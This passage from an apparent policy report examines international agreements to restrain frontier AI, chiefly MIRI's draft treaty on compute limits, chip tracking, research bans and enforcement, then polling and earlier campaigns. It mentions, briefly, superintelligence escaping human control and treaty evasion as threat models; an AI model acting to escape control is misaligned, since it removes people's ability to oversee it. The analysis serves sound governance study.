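The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a report by Politico, called the plan a "coalition of the willing" for AI. The label doesn't quite fit, because the plan needs the whole G20 to agree. Enikos also described the diplomacy as a minefield. Burnham has to overcome American reluctance, accommodate China's ambitions and withstand pressure from technology companies, with disagreements on his own side and very little time.

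### Many members or strong terms

The agreements since 2023 only loosely fit the common assumption that governments must choose between a weak agreement with many members and a strong one with few.

| Agreement | Members | US and China | Strongest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Study shared risks |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and leading companies | US only | Governments help to test models |
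| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Companies from both | Stop if risks pass the company's own limit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries | China only | General principles |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations | Both | Voluntary cooperation |
| US-China agreement, 2026 | Two countries | Both | Tell each other about incidents |

Bletchley is the best example of the trade-off between broad membership and strong terms. The full group agreed only to study the risks, while a smaller group without China agreed to testing. But a small group can agree to strong terms only if its members want them. The agreement between the US and China has two members and is still very weak. The Paris statement had weak terms, and the US still didn't sign it. The companies at Seoul could accept strong terms because each of them decided what the terms meant.

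In a simple model of this choice, an agreement can be only as strict as its least willing member will accept, and its effect is its strictness multiplied by the share of frontier development it covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US has 80 per cent of development and would accept a strictness of up to 1, China has 10 per cent and would accept up to 2, and the willing countries have the other 10 per cent and would accept up to 5.

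| Members | Strictness | Share covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| China and the willing countries | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| The willing countries alone | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The wide agreement is the weakest, but it has twice the effect of the next best. If the US would accept only 0.4, however, the wide agreement is worth 40, less than the willing countries could achieve alone, and at zero it is worth nothing. A weak global agreement is therefore worth pursuing only if the most reluctant power will accept real limits, and American statements since September suggest that the US would accept very little limit on development.

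The model understates the influence of small coalitions, because willing countries may control things that the others need, such as the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. Their influence can then exceed their share of development. But the model also overstates how much development an agreement would cover, since companies can move their work to a country outside it. Nor does it account for the possibility that a small group develops standards that others adopt later, as the members of the safety institute network have tried to do with testing.

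Bletchley produced a broad declaration on one day and a narrower agreement on the next. Burnham could also seek two agreements in 2027, with a modest text for the whole G20 and stricter rules for the countries prepared to accept them. Some of the 21 countries whose leaders called for mandatory testing in September 2026 would be natural members of the stricter group. Even if the US blocked the G20 text, it could not stop other countries from making their own agreement.

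## Proposals for a treaty among willing states

Researchers have already drafted agreements that governments could use to restrain frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is the most detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The draft therefore aims to stop everyone from building it, including the US and China, which would lead the coalition. Other writers would set a time limit, rely on smaller countries, or keep a treaty ready for use after a crisis.

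### The limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that ability before a system exists, so the draft limits the number of computing operations used in training. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
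|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, to retrain a model made before the agreement | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which American state laws begin to apply, and those laws let training continue. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its developer could not legally train it again. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using them but not retrain them on a large scale.

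Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. They admit that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the US would give up its lead. Those losses are acceptable if the risk of extinction is anywhere near the 10 per cent they cite as a common expert estimate, but a government that thought the risk was one in a million would have little reason to accept them.

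### Finding the chips

A limit on training would not work if countries could train in secret, so the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and could cap production, so that no member could build up a stockpile and then leave.

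Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and how soon governments could register them.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach the limit | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Governments would find a cluster of any given size at about the time it could finish a banned training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one in less than three hours, but a building that large is hard to hide. The draft gives members only 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100s, a deadline most countries would miss according to its drafters' own estimates for small clusters.

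### Restricting research

Limits on compute alone would gradually stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across many hidden sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

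To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team with an unusual idea might not need many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such rules but does not settle exactly which research to restrict.

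That omission matters because a ban on publishing ideas is harder to defend in a democracy than a ban on large data centres. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law violates free speech.

### Who decides, and in what order

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the US and China as its first members, and could act only if both countries agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and its director could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Other countries could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation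 Treaty.

This arrangement gives each superpower a veto over surprise inspections of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence agencies, which would keep watching each other whatever the council decided. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but it would reveal far less than the inspection itself.

The authors do not expect anyone to sign all this at once. In an appendix they describe one possible route in six stages:

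1. The US and China make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems.
2. They open secure channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The agreement takes effect and other countries join.
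5. Researchers and governments work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it.

The incident channel that the US and China announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage. The third stage is much harder because it is the first that would require either country to prepare to give something up.

### Is it like a wartime alliance?

To explain why rivals would agree to a treaty, MIRI compares it to a wartime alliance. Its examples include Athens and Sparta, the two sides in China's civil war, and Spain and Venice, which competed for the Mediterranean but fought the Ottomans together in 1571. Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War, nine years after fighting each other. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

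MIRI also uses the comparison to argue that governments will pay a great deal to survive. At its peak, the Second World War cost the US more than 40 per cent of its yearly economic output. MIRI expects halting AI to cost far less.

These cases show that governments hostile to each other can still cooperate, but they are weaker evidence that the cooperation would last. MIRI lists seven alliances, which by its dates lasted a median of four years. The longest, the Chinese alliance, lasted ten years before the two sides resumed their civil war. Scher and colleagues think a halt to AI might have to last for decades. MIRI's list also leaves out rivals who faced a common danger and failed to unite, so it cannot show how often such alliances form.

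A more basic difference is that Athens had nothing to gain by creating a Persian army of its own, whereas the US and China may each see superintelligence as a prize, and their own companies are trying to build it. A member of this coalition would be tempted to build superintelligence in the hope of controlling it, rather than just to leave the fighting to others, as a wartime ally might.

Arms control is a closer comparison than the wartime one, because it requires rivals to give up weapons that each would like to have. Scher and colleagues themselves modelled parts of the draft on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI prefers the wartime comparison because nuclear non-proliferation let a few powers keep their weapons, whereas its agreement would stop the superpowers too. If both governments came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, they would no longer be tempted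 to build it, and the wartime comparison would fit much better.

### How long hold-outs would need

An agreement between the US and China would still leave other countries free to continue developing AI. MIRI worries that AI researchers would move to those countries, or that a member would secretly run a project in one. Members would also have to pay for monitoring non-members, which might discourage small countries from joining early. MIRI proposes that the coalition give new members access to its computers and deny countries that refuse to join chips, chip-making machines and a market for their AI services.

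MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example, because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also have nuclear weapons. The treaty may still count as a success, since only these four countries have nuclear weapons outside it after more than fifty years, but by MIRI's reasoning a treaty on superintelligence would fail if even one country evaded it.

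A simple calculation shows how much time a shortage of chips might buy. Suppose that the hold-outs have one hundredth of the compute that a dangerous system needs, and that better methods cut the need threefold each year. After *t* years the need has fallen by a factor of 3 to the power *t*, so the hold-outs catch up when that factor reaches 100:

*t* = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If research limits halve the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, the need falls by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) each year, and the hold-outs take about 8.4 years.

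These figures are illustrative, and the starting gap of one hundredth is invented. The threefold rate is the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table gives results for threefold, tenfold and sixtyfold rates.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years with no research limits | Years if limits halve the rate |
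|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the fastest rate, the coalition would have little more than a year to bring in every serious hold-out. A single discovery could also shorten the time available. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A similar advance would shorten the 4.2 years by almost two.

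The calculation also assumes the hold-outs' compute stays the same. MIRI expects it to shrink, because chips wear out and the coalition would not sell replacements. If it shrank by a fifth each year, the hold-outs would need 5.3 years without research limits and about 14 years with them. Chip controls are therefore much more useful when research is slow. If smuggling let the hold-outs' compute grow by half each year, they would need only about three years without research limits. Large-scale smuggling is plausible, since Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have already reached China that way.

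The same arithmetic explains why the draft restricts research inside the coalition. If methods improved threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. However, halving the rate of progress may be optimistic. Barnett points out that rules for human researchers would slow progress much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

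### When the limits would end

MIRI's draft has no end date. MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the limits, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems, but does not include them in the draft. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) tries to fill this gap. It assumes that NATO members and China have agreed on a training limit, which they would raise in steps as AI became safer to develop.

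Finke looked for precedents in treaties on weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them lists conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly cover how an unhappy member can leave.

A fixed end date is easy to check, but AI may not be safe by then, and companies could spend the time preparing to race again. A period without AI accidents is little better as a condition for lifting the limits, because stronger models may be unsafe even if weak ones are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately. Finke thinks progress on safety would be the most accurate condition, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

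Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

Under Finke's version, a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal until the time ran out. Under MIRI's draft, either superpower could keep the limits forever by refusing to relax them. Governments would probably sign Finke's version more readily, but for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, keeping the limits too long is a much smaller mistake than lifting them too early.

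The two plans also differ on how a country could leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members might need to respond if an outsider began building one. MIRI requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine the US or China doing that. But under Finke's terms, a departing superpower would keep all its chips and could start a banned training run the day after it left.

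### Would China cheat, or win?

Opponents of a pause often say that China would overtake the US. Scher and colleagues agree that this would happen if the US stopped alone, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that stops both countries would prevent this, provided each can tell whether the other has stopped.

Under the draft, American companies would keep their better existing models but still lose most of their advantage in making new ones. The US has far more chips than China, but neither country could train a new model above a limit that Chinese developers have already passed.

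MIRI responds to the fear of cheating by saying that the draft assumes neither side will trust the other. Satellites can spot large data centres, and each country would check the technical body's findings against its own intelligence. It is harder to know whether the two governments would allow enough inspection. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues think China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares such plans to the failed 1940s proposals for international control of atomic energy, and suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums as a first step.

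In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long two rivals could sustain a pause. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy. That would give the leader some time to discover cheating and respond.

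The time a secret project would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, because Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months. A project begun after two years would need only 5.7 months. To deter cheating, the countries would have to spend more and more on monitoring, and in Gan's example the agreement is no longer worth the cost after 18.9 months. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to begin if it cost twice as much.

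Gan stresses that these numbers are illustrative and depend on assumptions about what each country wants. Even so, they are a problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause between the US and China. Five years is nearly twice as long as the pause with cheap monitoring. MIRI's draft treaty might last longer than Gan's example, because the council could cap chip production, which would slow the growth in compute that makes cheating easier.

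### Could enforcement start a war?

If a country inside or outside the coalition appeared to be building superintelligence, MIRI's draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" against it. Members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

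Critics can reasonably object that this could cause the kind of disaster the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already use force against weapons programmes when they feel threatened. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that clear rules would therefore make such attacks rarer and more limited. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, avoid harming civilians where practical and stop once the danger was over.

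Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the US and China do, so an air strike on one of their data centres could start a nuclear war. The threat would therefore be least believable against the countries most able to build superintelligence. The council would review each attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the US or China could block any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues mention a less dangerous option that they left out of the draft. Each superpower could install switches in the other's chip clusters, so that it could shut them down permanently without firing a missile. Countries could also put important data centres on neutral territory, where the host could seize them if the owner left the agreement. These ideas deserve more attention than the clause on military force, although a government would need to trust its rival a great deal to give it such a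 switch.

### Who would hold the power?

The draft would let governments track researchers, inspect private data centres and forbid publications. Dean Ball objected to the 2025 superintelligence statement partly because he feared a global body with such powers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might end up with more power than any government has ever had.

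This is a strong reply for those who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away would compare the agreement with ordinary regulation and probably find its restrictions on research excessive. Countries other than the US and China would have almost no say in the rules, and the reply barely addresses their position.

Some researchers have therefore designed an agreement for middle powers, which have some influence but cannot build frontier AI themselves. They argue that these countries lose if a superpower builds superintelligence. If the superpower loses control of it, everyone may die, and if the superpower keeps control, it may stop respecting weaker countries' independence. The agreement would commit middle powers to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, and could use the verification rules in MIRI's draft.

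Smaller countries have led arms agreements before, as with landmines, but they would need a way to pressure Washington and Beijing. Their best chance is to restrict the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-making machines, and two of the three main suppliers of the memory in AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. AI chips usually last only a few years, so an export ban would do more damage each year. But the Netherlands and South Korea depend on the US for their defence, and neither is likely to risk that protection unless many other countries join in.

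Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers instead build up factories, robots and semiconductor plants, and ensure that any nuclear weapons they have could survive a first strike, so that a superpower could not ignore them. They would then press for any superintelligence to refuse orders to crush them. This might protect a country from a superpower that controls its AI, but not from an AI that nobody controls, which is the danger that MIRI cares about most.

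### Keeping a treaty ready for a crisis

Neither the US nor China is willing to sign anything like MIRI's draft, as Scher and colleagues admit. They hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better arguments will be enough and expect serious international rules only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They advise governments to draft those rules now.

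Wilkinson and colleagues use the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down chemicals called HFCs. A complete American-led draft was ready years before countries agreed to it, so they could move quickly when the politics changed. A similar AI treaty would need a settled core, covering its main obligations and how to enforce them, and optional parts that governments could choose to suit the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose that countries agree in advance on "red lines", such as using AI to design biological weapons, that would trigger a response.

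Not every crisis produces rules. From earlier cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the best chance comes when:

- the cause is clear
- the harm falls on all the major powers about equally
- people trust the relevant experts
- an existing institution can take charge

The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions and led to stricter rules for banks. The COVID-19 pandemic did not meet them, and governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and left the World Health Organization without enforcement powers.

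The breach at OpenAI in July 2026 met few of these conditions. Its cause was fairly clear, but the damage was small, the best-known victims were technology companies rather than governments, and no international body had authority over the company. The US and China set up their incident channel two months later but did not limit AI development.

Waiting for a larger crisis is particularly risky with AI. Barnett notes that a company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but somebody else can run a copy on a few. The best openly available models fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's hard drive. If a dangerous model had already spread, governments could not prove to each other that they had deleted every copy, and they would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett thinks a government's refusal to accept inspections can be reversed,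 but the release of a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. A treaty drafted in advance could therefore help a great deal after another breach like July's, but could do little once a much more capable model had leaked.

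## What experiments and earlier campaigns show

PauseAI, ControlAI and the people drafting treaties all assume that persuasion or public pressure can change what governments do about AI. Their own campaigns are too recent to show whether this is true, so the best evidence comes from experiments on protest, from polls, and from campaigns about earlier technologies.

### Do radical protesters help moderate ones?

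Stop AI blocks doorways while PauseAI marches legally, so Stop AI could make PauseAI look reasonable or guilty by association. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate group. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical goals and whether it used moderate or radical tactics, but always described the second group in the same way.

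One experiment concerned animal rights. The radical goal was to end all human use of animals, and the radical tactics included blocking the offices of meat producers, pouring blood over delivery trucks and sometimes advocating violence. The other concerned climate change, and its radical activists damaged property and threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees.

Radical tactics by the other group slightly raised support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it marched peacefully. The difference was about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. At that size, a random person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a random person from the comparison condition roughly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if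 tactics made no difference.

Radical goals did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment. This counts against the argument that campaigners should demand a ban on superintelligence because doing so makes milder rules look reasonable. The radical groups themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, radical goals reduced support for a group about twice as much as radical tactics did.

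The design probably exaggerates the benefit to moderates because, as Simpson and colleagues admit, reading about two groups in quick succession encourages people to contrast them. Over several months, people may forget which group did what, and opponents have a strong incentive to conflate them. News reports have already linked PauseAI to the attack on Sam Altman's house.

Other studies have had mixed results. For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain and 455 in the US fake newspaper articles about protests. In Britain, where the dispute was over sustainable food at a university, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the US, where it was over fracking, the flank's only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Other researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in 2022. Those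 who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but the survey had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the change.

In six experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the movements behind them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Simpson and colleagues found no similar harm to people's views on animal rights or climate policy. A small benefit to moderate groups therefore seems plausible, but it would be a poor reason to break the law.

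None of these studies involved AI, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested messages about AI risk in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is encouraging for Gideon Futerman's proposed alliance between the AI safety and AI ethics camps, because it suggests that one camp's warnings need not distract people from the other's.

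### What people agree with in polls

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026 in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. Earlier that month, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, covered a poll in which half of voters thought so. The difference between the polls could come from the wording, the people surveyed or the alarming news in between.

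Support for stronger measures depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. So at least a third supported both, even though a company can't pause and develop slowly at the same time. These respondents were probably expressing a general wish for caution.

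The same problem affects polls on a ban. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared almost two weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so respondents had probably seen only a short description of it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. These answers are compatible if people want ordinary AI to continue but don't want superintelligence built. A pause on all frontier training would go further than that.

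Even the same wording can get very different results. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. When Harvard students put the same sentence to 273 undergraduates the next year, only about 40 per cent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Survey questions are more informative when they make people choose between two goals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Rising anger matters to protest groups because angry people are more likely to turn up than people who merely agree.

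### How much AI affects votes

Very few people name AI when pollsters ask them for the most important issue. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), which runs to September 2026, asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and lets people answer in their own words. One per cent named the advancement of computers and technology.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) shows how much a question's format affects the answers. Pew asked which one issue people would most like their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Of the 1,793 people who answered in their own words, 2 per cent named technology or AI and 27 per cent named the economy. Another 1,761 people chose from a short list that left out AI, and 47 per cent picked the economy.

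Even when a poll lists AI as an option, few voters choose it if they can pick only one issue. When Puck (2026) asked voters in June to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" from such a list, 1 per cent chose AI. In July, 2 per cent chose AI and 29 per cent chose the cost of living.

Polls that don't force voters to choose between issues make AI look much more important. In a survey described in Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81 per cent of voters called it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs. The headline of Tech Insider's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) gives a similar impression. But voters can want a candidate to have an AI plan and still base their vote on another issue, such as food prices.

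The midterm elections support the lower figures. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a congressional district where 250,000 people vote, that would be 2,500 people. If they all voted on AI alone and four in five wanted tougher rules, a candidate who promised such rules would get 2,000 of their votes and the opponent would get 500. The lead of 1,500 votes would be 0.6 per cent of the total, enough to decide only a very close race.

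In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 per cent of senior congressional staffers thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. A legislator whose advisers believe this has little electoral reason to spend time on superintelligence, even if a ban is popular.

The voters in Buchanan's poll nevertheless placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities, and Chow thinks anger over them helped Democrats win. These findings are hard to reconcile with the 1 per cent figure, unless people who worry about a data centre's effect on their electricity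 bill count that as a cost-of-living concern.

Either party could still make AI its own issue. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 51 per cent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI. On each of the survey's eleven other subjects, the share was at most 33 per cent. A politician who took up AI safety would therefore face fewer voters who already side with a party on the issue than one who took up abortion or immigration.

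### Three campaigns against earlier technologies

Scientists paused some genetic research in 1974, Americans campaigned in the 1980s to freeze the nuclear arms race, and governments banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The table compares the conditions those campaigns faced with the conditions for frontier AI.

| | Recombinant DNA | Landmines | Nuclear freeze | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
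| Who had to stop | A small number of laboratories | Dozens of armies and manufacturers | Two superpowers | A few companies, mostly in the US and China |
| Commercial value | Little as yet | Very low | Large military contracts | Very high |
| Ease of detection | Hard | Victims reveal use, but stockpiles are easy to hide | Missiles and large tests easy, warhead production hard | Large data centres easy, small clusters and new methods hard |
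| Visible harm | None | Thousands of deaths and injuries a year | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and fallout from tests | Cyberattacks and harm linked to chatbots, but no catastrophe |

### The 1974 pause in genetic research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a strain of bacteria related to those in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973, after others had found an easier way to join DNA, researchers at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

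In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No violation of this pause is known.

The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California, where the Future of Life Institute later held its 2017 AI conference. They replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, made similar rules a condition of its funding. The NIH began to relax them within about two years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. Congress considered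 several bills but passed none.

Within months, the scientists achieved a measured change in how a technology developed, the highest level on this report's scale. It helped that the signatories included people who would otherwise have been doing the experiments, that their letter defined exactly what to stop, and that a single agency could withhold money from many of those who refused to stop.

Frontier AI also has few developers, and the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 likewise understood the work that worried them. But Berg's group stopped its own experiments first, whereas the AI staff asked the government to prepare a way to stop everyone. The biologists risked losing a few months' lead and perhaps a prize. An AI company that paused alone could lose customers and investors, and unlike the biologists, it does not depend on government grants.

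Commercial pressure soon tested the genetic engineering rules as well. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it as safe. Biologists would probably have found it much harder to get a pause if they had first called for one after an industry existed, which is when AI campaigners began.

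### The landmine treaty

Six organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Anti-personnel mines can cost as little as $3 each, stay in the ground after a war ends, and mostly kill or injure civilians. Campaigners brought survivors to meet diplomats, and retired generals argued that armies could manage without mines.

Governments first tried to restrict landmines by tightening an existing treaty on conventional weapons. Its members decided by consensus, so the least willing states could block a ban, and the talks ended in May 1996 with only modest restrictions. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised them by inviting them back to sign a complete ban before the end of 1997.

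Austria drafted the Mine Ban Treaty, and governments negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The US wanted an exception for mines in Korea and a delay before some obligations began. The other governments refused, and the US did not join. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

More than 160 countries joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded annual deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before new wars raised them again. The US, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

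The landmine ban is the best precedent for a coalition of the willing. The G20 also works by consensus, so Andy Burnham may need to move his Manchester Compact to another forum if the US blocks it. But landmines were much easier to ban than AI would be, because a country that clears its minefields makes its own people safer even if Russia keeps mines. A country gains little from banning superintelligence if an American or Chinese company builds it anyway.

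Axworthy's coalition also asked its members to give up anti-personnel mines, a cheap weapon of limited military value. Five members left when they later came to see mines as important to their survival. Governments that regard AI as decisive for their security would be at least as tempted to leave an AI treaty. Campaigners against mines also had photographs of injured children, while the July 2026 breach at OpenAI injured no one, so diplomats had no wounded victims to meet.

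### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the US and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple enough to put on a ballot, and voters in parts of western Massachusetts approved it that November. Volunteers then took it to town meetings, churches and city councils across the country.

About a million people demonstrated in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. Polls commonly found that around 70 per cent of Americans supported a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes that August, but in November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House passed a non-binding version in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, and the Senate blocked it that October.

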